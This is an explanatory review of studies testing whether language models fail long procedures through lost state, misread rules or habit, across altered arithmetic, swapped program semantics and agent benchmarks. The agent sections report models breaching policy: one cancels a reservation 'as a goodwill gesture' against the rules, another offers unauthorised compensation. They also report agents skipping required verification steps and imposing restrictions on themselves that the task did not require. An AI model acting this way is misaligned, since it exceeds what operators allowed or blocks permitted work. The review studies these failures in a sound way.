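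One of the tasks is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. To add 35 and 46 in base 9, we first add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 82, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it would be 81. In the comprehension check, the model has to give the number that comes after, for example, 38. A model that has understood base 9 should answer 40, and one still using base 10 should answer 39.

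GPT-4 got these scores when prompted to reason step by step. In the programming task, it had to predict what a program returns in an invented version of Python in which list positions start at 1 instead of 0.

| Task | Familiar version | Altered version | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98.2% | 38.6% in base 9 | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | 73.5% | 24.8% counting from 1 | 90.9% |

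If GPT-4 misunderstood base 9 about 10 percent of the time, that would explain only a small part of the 60-point drop in addition. GPT-3.5 passed the programming check only 25.9 percent of the time, so it may have scored 10.6 percent on the altered programs simply because it hadn't understood the rule.

A model that passes the check but fails the task may have gone back to the familiar rule, or it may have made mistakes in carrying out the new one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered task may be harder in itself, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. Practice also matters, as GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

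### Changed rules in long programs

GPT-4 is now very old, but Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar check with longer procedures in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for what every symbol does. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" means subtract and "−" means add. In another they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which the models would rarely have seen.

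Before the main test, the models had to match rules with descriptions in words. Most were nearly perfect with all three sets of rules. The next table shows the percentage of short, human-written programs for which each model predicted all the final values correctly. The rules were written in two styles, and these results are for the more detailed one.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
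|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |

The new symbols control for unfamiliarity, because the model has to learn what each one means. QwQ 32B succeeded on 86 percent of programs with new symbols, so it could find and follow unfamiliar rules. Its 7 percent success rate with swapped meanings suggests that the old meaning of "+" interfered.

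It is somewhat unclear how closely the versions match. Thimmaiah and colleagues describe the swapped programs as transformed in one place and as identical to the originals in another. If the program text stayed the same, exchanging "<" and ">" would change both the calculations and how often the loops run.

The results for longer programs bear more directly on long procedures. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on all three sets of programs.

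| Programs | Median lines | Median steps run | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 20 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 180 | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | 190 | 69% | 39% | 47% |

Gemini followed the swapped rules almost perfectly in short programs, but in the random programs it did much worse than under the usual rules. It had evidently understood the swapped rules, since a simple misreading should have caused trouble in the short programs too.

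The random programs have far more text and much deeper nesting of loops and conditions than the translated ones, but they run for about as many steps, so the number of steps isn't the main reason for this drop. The new symbols also take up about twice as many tokens in the random programs, which may explain part of the symbols' effect.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for a full trace, with the rules applied at every step. Gemini got 32 percent of these traces completely right under the usual rules and 35 percent under the swapped meanings. Its failures on this task therefore had little to do with the changed rules.

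### When only a verdict is needed

A follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), removed the need for a long answer. The model only has to say whether a program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks. Here the new symbols seemed to lower accuracy more than the swapped meanings did. On programs written by people, accuracy fell by a median of 32 points with new symbols and 19 points with swapped meanings.

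This result is less contradictory than it looks, because the swap affects only a small part of the test. The test has equal numbers of programs with each of five errors and with no error. Swapping multiplication and division affects division by zero but not the other four errors, such as using a variable before declaring it. A model that ignored the swap would mainly miss division by zero and could still score about 83 percent.

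The three strongest models scored between 71 and 81 percent with swapped meanings, no better than they would have scored by ignoring the swap. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on division by zero. Under one style of rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98 percent with new symbols and 77 percent with swapped meanings, much as in the earlier study. The larger median drop with new symbols comes mainly from weaker models, which may rely on familiar words such as "break" to spot an error.

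### A matched pair for procedures in words

A *matched pair* is two versions of a task that differ only in the feature under study. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* comes close to this by pairing five standard algorithms with slight variations that have the same code length and computational complexity, and by hiding the functions' names.

Models can produce the output of some familiar algorithms without running them, as La Malfa and colleagues found with sorting. The familiar version of a task then requires less execution than the altered one, even if the two look equally long. A fair comparison needs a familiar procedure whose result the model can't easily guess.

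The design that follows is a proposal, not a published experiment. The familiar procedure is based on the Luhn algorithm, which catches typing errors in card numbers. For a number with an even count of digits, it works like this:

1. Set the total to 0 and start with the leftmost digit.
2. If the digit is in an odd position (first, third and so on), double it, then subtract 9 if the result is more than 9.
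3. Add the result to the total.
4. If any digits remain, move one place right and go back to step 2.
5. Report the total.

The altered procedure changes only the word "odd", which becomes "even", and the examples in brackets. To keep the arithmetic the same, researchers would also swap the two digits in each pair, so that 5274 becomes 2547.

| Rule applied | Number | Values added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
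| Familiar rule | 5274 | 1, 2, 5, 4 | 12 |
| Altered rule | 2547 | 2, 1, 4, 5 | 12 |
| Familiar rule, by mistake | 2547 | 4, 5, 8, 7 | 24 |

The correct runs have the same number of steps, double the same digits and reach the same total after every pair. The familiar rule gives a different total on the altered number, so researchers could tell when a model had used it, much as they can use the IFFR to recognise an undoubled answer. They could use numbers with hundreds of digits and ask for the total after each digit. To check comprehension, they could first ask the model which digits of a short number it should double.

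| Familiar version | Altered version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with length | Accuracy falls equally, with similar errors | Errors in execution |
| Mostly correct | Doubles the wrong digits from the start | A misreading if the model fails the check, or habit if it passes |
| Mostly correct | Starts correctly, then doubles the wrong digits | A return to the familiar rule, or a lost position |
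| Mostly correct | Doubles the right digits but makes more arithmetic slips | The altered rule is harder to execute |

A model that is off by one digit would double the wrong digits even if it were applying the altered rule. But the same error can happen in the familiar version, where the model would then double the even positions. If the model doubles the wrong digits much more often in the altered version, its tendency to apply the familiar rule probably explains the difference.

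The main problem is that one version can be harder than the other even when the arithmetic is identical. The model has probably seen the familiar rule many times, so the altered one may be harder to apply. A third version could test this by keeping the familiar rule but replacing "odd" and "even" with invented words that the prompt defines. If accuracy fell as much with the invented words as with the altered rule, unfamiliarity alone could explain the drop. If it fell only with the altered rule, interference from the familiar rule would be a better explanation. Researchers could also add worked examples of the altered rule, since worked examples closed most of GPT-4's gap in base 9.

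## Agent tests: storing the state outside the model

Researchers can also test the execution explanation directly by storing the state in software and showing the model only what it needs. Failures that then disappear were probably caused by the model having to keep track of the state, while those that remain need another explanation. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run and the Turing machines with trimmed history both used this method.

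Agents that call tools and talk to users have a messier state. It includes which steps are finished, cancelled by the user, or waiting for something else. Software that tracks this state may also give the model its next step or block a wrong action. The inference works only if the software only stores the state.

### Showing, instructing and blocking

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests models on a purchasing project in which some steps can't start until others are finished. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, changes some prerequisites, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. To carry out a step, the model writes a line with the step's code and a new work-order number. A run succeeds only if the model carries out every step it should, repeats a step only when the user orders it to, and does nothing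 else.

The researchers compared four levels of help:

- **Transcript:** the model works out the state from the conversation.
- **Checklist:** every turn includes an accurate list of each step's status.
- **Directive:** every turn includes a line about the current request, such as a note that the step is already done.
- **Enforcement:** the model gets the directive, and the software also refuses any step that is finished, cancelled or blocked.

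These are the percentages of successful runs on ten-step projects, with 128 runs for each figure.

| Help | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25 | 38 | 80 |
| Checklist | 32 | 55 | 80 |
| Directive | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| Enforcement | 98 | 98 | 95 |

For Qwen3-235B without thinking, the checklist removed only about a quarter of the failures. It should have removed nearly all of them if losing the state were the whole problem. In one run, the model had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the insurance again. The model acknowledged in its reply that the checklist marked this step as done, then booked the insurance a second time.

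The best evidence that models lose track of state comes from longer projects with more prerequisites. On these, the checklist raised Qwen3-235B's success rate with thinking from 63 to 88 percent, removing about two thirds of the failures. This model could evidently use an accurate record when it had one.

Models running without thinking may need to do more than read a record of the state. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70 percent of ten-step projects when it had to write its own checklist, compared with 55 percent when it received an accurate one. Its own checklist could contain mistakes, so better information can't explain the difference. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing the state down affects a model's behaviour more than reading it does.

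Some failures came from the wording of the instructions. An earlier prompt didn't say that each step should happen only once, and models took a new mention of a finished step as an instruction to repeat it. Adding that rule raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's successes with thinking from 16 to 32 out of 32 runs, with only the transcript to rely on, so the model could already track the state. Enforcement would have blocked the same repeated steps, but someone who saw only that result might have blamed the model's memory.

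The software blocks a forbidden step whether the model forgot the state, misread the rule or ignored it, so success under enforcement shows very little about why a model failed without it. A simple program that remembers nothing and attempts every request scores 99 percent with the same enforcement.

The software can also cause failures. A separate call to the model matches each request to a step, and these matches were almost always right when the requests used standard wording. When another model rewrote the requests, about 2.4 percent of the matches were wrong, or roughly one per project. Success fell from 92 to 58 percent with directives and from 100 to 78 percent with enforcement. The results with the transcript or checklist didn't change significantly.

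The answer format also caused errors. Qwen3.6-35B often wrote that a step was already done and then added the line that booked it again. This didn't happen when real tool calls replaced the written lines, so the repeated steps are weak evidence that the model had lost track of the state.

### Airline rules

The same researchers tried their software on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent serves a simulated customer and has a policy document and tools that can change bookings. The cancellation tool doesn't check whether the policy allows a cancellation, so the agent has to check.

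Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice with each kind of help.

| Help | Tasks passed | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 26 |
| Booking facts and relevant rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning, but a repeated call goes through | 49% | 8 |
| Rule-breaking calls blocked | 54% | 0 |

The three kinds of help had similar pass rates, given the uncertainty in each. All three also did more than store information. For example, the display computed how old a booking was and which rules already prohibited a change. Without it, the model could look up the booking but had to apply the policy itself. The improvement may therefore come as much from help with the rules as from help with the state.

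In one of the runs with warnings, the model acknowledged that a reservation did not meet the cancellation policy, but then cited a verbal assurance from a colleague and wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture." The model had the relevant facts and understood the rule, so this was a failure to follow the instruction.

Blocking made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73 percent of tasks without it and 75.5 percent with it. This model rarely attempted a change that the policy prohibited. Most of its wrong changes were permitted actions with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment, which the software could not catch. The software could have caught an error in only 3.5 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's runs, compared with 24 percent of Qwen3-235B's.

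### Remembering to look

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests *prospective memory*, remembering to do something at the right time. It simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step the model continues with an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any of its 81 scored tasks is due. Some cues appear in the story. Others are on a clock or in a source such as email, which the model sees only if it checks.

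The main score combines missed tasks and wrong choices:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

If ten tasks are due and a model does six of them plus two that aren't due, its F1 is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 0.67. Liu and Gabriel tried eight set-ups on eight models, and the best set-up averaged 0.65.

In Zhang, Kweon and Han's own comparison on PM-Bench, showing the record worked best for Qwen3-235B. It raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.77 and reduced *false alarms*, tasks the model did when they weren't due, from about eight per run to one. The model already rarely acted on cancelled or rescheduled tasks, at about four times per run, and it nearly stopped doing so. The number of cues it missed in the story fell from about eight to between two and three.

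The record didn't help with cues that the model had to look for. Qwen3-235B still missed about 12 of the 26 tasks tied to the clock and all 15 tied to other hidden sources. Such misses made up about three quarters of its total without the record and nine tenths with it. The model had a record of what it was waiting for but didn't check whether it had happened. That is partly a planning failure, because the model has to decide when to look. Automatic reminders helped only a little in Liu and Gabriel's tests. Even with a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, models completed just 15.8 percent of the tasks that depended on sources other than the clock.

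Stronger control could also lower scores. When the software blocked every task that it didn't classify as due, Qwen3.6-35B's F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The software blocked about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct. The model's ability to keep the state can't explain that drop.

### StateM and the knowledge in its checks

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why an agent that can do each part of a task still fails the whole. A *knowledge gap* ("epistemic" in the paper) means a relevant fact or method isn't available when the agent needs it. A *compliance gap* means the agent has the right procedure but doesn't complete it. A *procedural-memory gap* means the agent doesn't apply a lesson from an earlier run.

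StateM is software that divides a task into phases, such as planning, execution and review. A file called a *runbook* contains instructions for each phase and checks that the agent must pass before moving on. The software records the current phase and any unfinished obligations, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long history. Some checks run as programs, while others only require the agent to confirm that it has done something.

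Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. The model succeeded in 92.1 percent of attempts with StateM, compared with 83.1 percent in an earlier published run without it. The researchers did not rerun the earlier test with the same version of the agent software, so it isn't a matched control. The table shows the largest improvements they list, with five attempts per task.

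| Task | Without StateM | With StateM | What StateM added |
|---|---|---|---|
| configure-git-webserver | 0 | 5 | A test of the finished service from a user's side |
| dna-insert | 0 | 5 | Checks of the biology and the primers (short DNA strands used in copying) |
| dna-assembly | 1 | 5 | Checks of the primers, melting temperature and assembly |
| filter-js-from-html | 0 | 4 | Checks on what to extract from a web page |
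| db-wal-recovery | 2 | 5 | Preserving data before running anything destructive |
| protein-assembly | 2 | 5 | A list of constraints and a self-review |

Another six tasks gained one or two successes each. Together, the 12 tasks account for 35 extra successes, out of a net gain of about 40 on the whole benchmark.

The web-server task fits the compliance explanation best. GPT-5.5 could already set up each part of the server, but it didn't reliably check at the end that the parts worked together. StateM made it copy a project from the server, change it, send it back and load the result before finishing. But even here, StateM supplied a specific test as well as a place to store progress.

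The DNA tasks are much weaker evidence, because their checks contain biological knowledge. The grader for DNA insertion also requires the leftmost valid position, which the task description doesn't mention. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated feedback can add this convention to the runbook. A model that succeeds after that may never have had trouble keeping track of the state.

The researchers did not test StateM's components separately, but they did test DeepSeek V4 Flash with two versions of the runbook. With the version developed for GPT-5.5, the model's score went from 82.7 to 82.0 percent. With a version adapted to DeepSeek, it rose to 88.1 percent. StateM stored the state in both cases, so the improvement came from the runbook's content. Some of that content may have helped by better enforcing steps the model already knew, but the scores aren't enough to separate this effect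 from that of added knowledge.

On a second benchmark, BusinessBench, GPT-5.6 Luna improved by 5.6 points on the tasks that the researchers used to write the runbooks, but by only 0.6 points on new tasks of the same types. This is another reason for caution, because if most of the benefit came from storing the state, it should have carried over better to the new tasks.

### Instructions that change

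All these interventions treat the instructions as fixed and separate from the state. In a long conversation, the user may change the instructions too. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) treats each instruction as an object with a status, such as active, replaced, revoked or expired.

Suppose a user asks for a table in every answer, then writes, "Skip the table this once." The model should leave the table out of its next reply and include one again in the reply after that. If the user had written "no more tables", the model should leave tables out of every later reply. Either way, it has to track which instructions are in force, just as it has to track the total in a running sum.

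Yang separates two kinds of error. *Omission* means breaking an instruction that is still active, and *residue* means following one that no longer applies. A test that scores only active instructions can miss residue. For example, a reply may follow every active instruction and still include a table the user no longer wants.

Yang trained three Qwen3 models to list the current instructions at the start of their thinking. The training rewarded good answers, accurate lists, and reasoning without repetition or invented instructions. The table shows how many percentage points the share of fully correct turns fell over 30 turns on SEQUOR, a benchmark in which users add and replace instructions.

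| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 3.0 |

The untrained 32B model did best at the start of the three untrained models, so its later failures weren't due to a general inability to follow such instructions. A plausible explanation is that it lost track of which instructions still applied. But the main results don't separate the effect of writing the list from the effect of the other training. The trained 32B model also improved by an average of 8.6 points on single-turn benchmarks, where there were no earlier instructions to track.

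The benefit also depended on the kind of conversation. On MultiChallenge, a set of conversations in which users don't withdraw instructions, Yang's 32B model scored 50.9 percent, while a version trained on complex single requests scored 57.8 percent.

If a trained model includes an unwanted table, its list can help show why. If the list still marks the table as active, the model probably failed to update the state, whereas if the list is correct, the model probably failed to act on it. The first error is a failure of state tracking, but because the instructions are part of the state, it is also a failure to follow the user's latest instruction in the everyday sense.

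### Operating procedures

Companies write *standard operating procedures* for routine work such as checking a new business customer or handling a complaint. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used SOP-Bench, a collection of such procedures, to compare giving a model the whole procedure with having a server track its progress and release one step at a time. Their main score counted a correct answer only if the model had called at least half of the expected tools.

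Ministral 3 8B, the smallest of the four models, improved from 61.0 to 67.5 percent. The share of runs in which it called enough tools rose from 76 to 95 percent, while its accuracy in those runs stayed about the same. Schabert and Peters conclude that the model could carry out single steps but couldn't reconstruct the procedure from a long document. Counting every correct answer, however, reduces the gain to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. None of the other three models improved significantly, and one got slightly worse.

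Besides keeping track of the model's place in the procedure, the server also gave shorter instructions, prevented the model from looking ahead, and added advice such as treating an empty tool result as success. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these features.

Stronger models skipped steps too. In the procedure for checking business customers, 48 percent of Kimi K2.5's correct answers came from runs in which it used none of the required verification tools. Checking only the answer would miss this. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since renamed SOPBench, checks the rules, the final database and the order of actions separately. If a procedure requires proof of insurance before renewing a vehicle's registration, an agent that skips the check can still leave the database correct when the vehicle is insured.

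Some researchers classify the failures, but often by their form rather than by their cause. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,895 failed checks from six models and found that 76 percent involved a missing tool call. A call can be missing because the model lost track of a step, misinterpreted when it applied, or treated it as already done. Under their definition, a call with the wrong details can also count as missing. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that most violations involved the order of tool calls, but this doesn't show why the order was wrong.

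*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) comes closer to identifying causes. It examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 got full marks but another model flagged a violation, and confirmed the violation in 30. In 13 cases GPT-5 broke the policy, for example by offering unauthorised compensation. In 11 it misstated the policy, which is better evidence of misunderstanding than breaking it.

*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, classifies failures by cause most directly. Human reviewers checked the label on each of 2,096 failures.

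| Problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing information, or failing to put it together | 30.2% |
| Failing to take or adjust an available action | 21.3% |
| Restrictions the agent imposed on itself | 18.9% |
| Errors in the state or in updating it | 6.4% |
| Execution errors | 2.0% |

State and execution errors were therefore a small minority under these labels, but the labels can overlap. One agent wrongly assumed that a record was missing and saved a note to try again only after another entry arrived. It was still waiting on day 24. The agent remembered and followed its note, but the note contained a condition that the task didn't require. A reviewer could reasonably call this a misunderstanding, a self-imposed restriction or a wrong state.

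### Realism and control

Agent tests include difficulties that a running-sum test leaves out. An agent has to find the relevant rule in a long document, choose the right tool, and deal with customers who want an exception. It can also skip a required check and still get the right answer. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds needs to know about these failures.

But agent tests give researchers less control over the cause of a failure. Researchers can change one total in a running sum and leave the rest of the conversation alone, whereas one different action in an airline task can change the customer's next message and everything that follows. An agent task may also allow several orders of steps, and the steps may be hard.

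A model could lose marks for following its instructions if the benchmark's expected answer is wrong. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure from SOP-Bench because a faulty tool meant that following the procedure correctly gave the wrong result in 41 percent of cases. An older version of τ²-bench included a reference solution that cancelled a reservation in violation of the policy.

Researchers could regain some control while keeping the real policy and tools. They could keep the customer's messages the same and test the same model with two displays, one showing only the facts about the booking and the other showing only the rule that applies. If showing the facts removed most of the errors, the model had probably failed to look them up or keep track of them. If showing the rule helped more, the model had probably failed to find it in the policy or to keep applying it.
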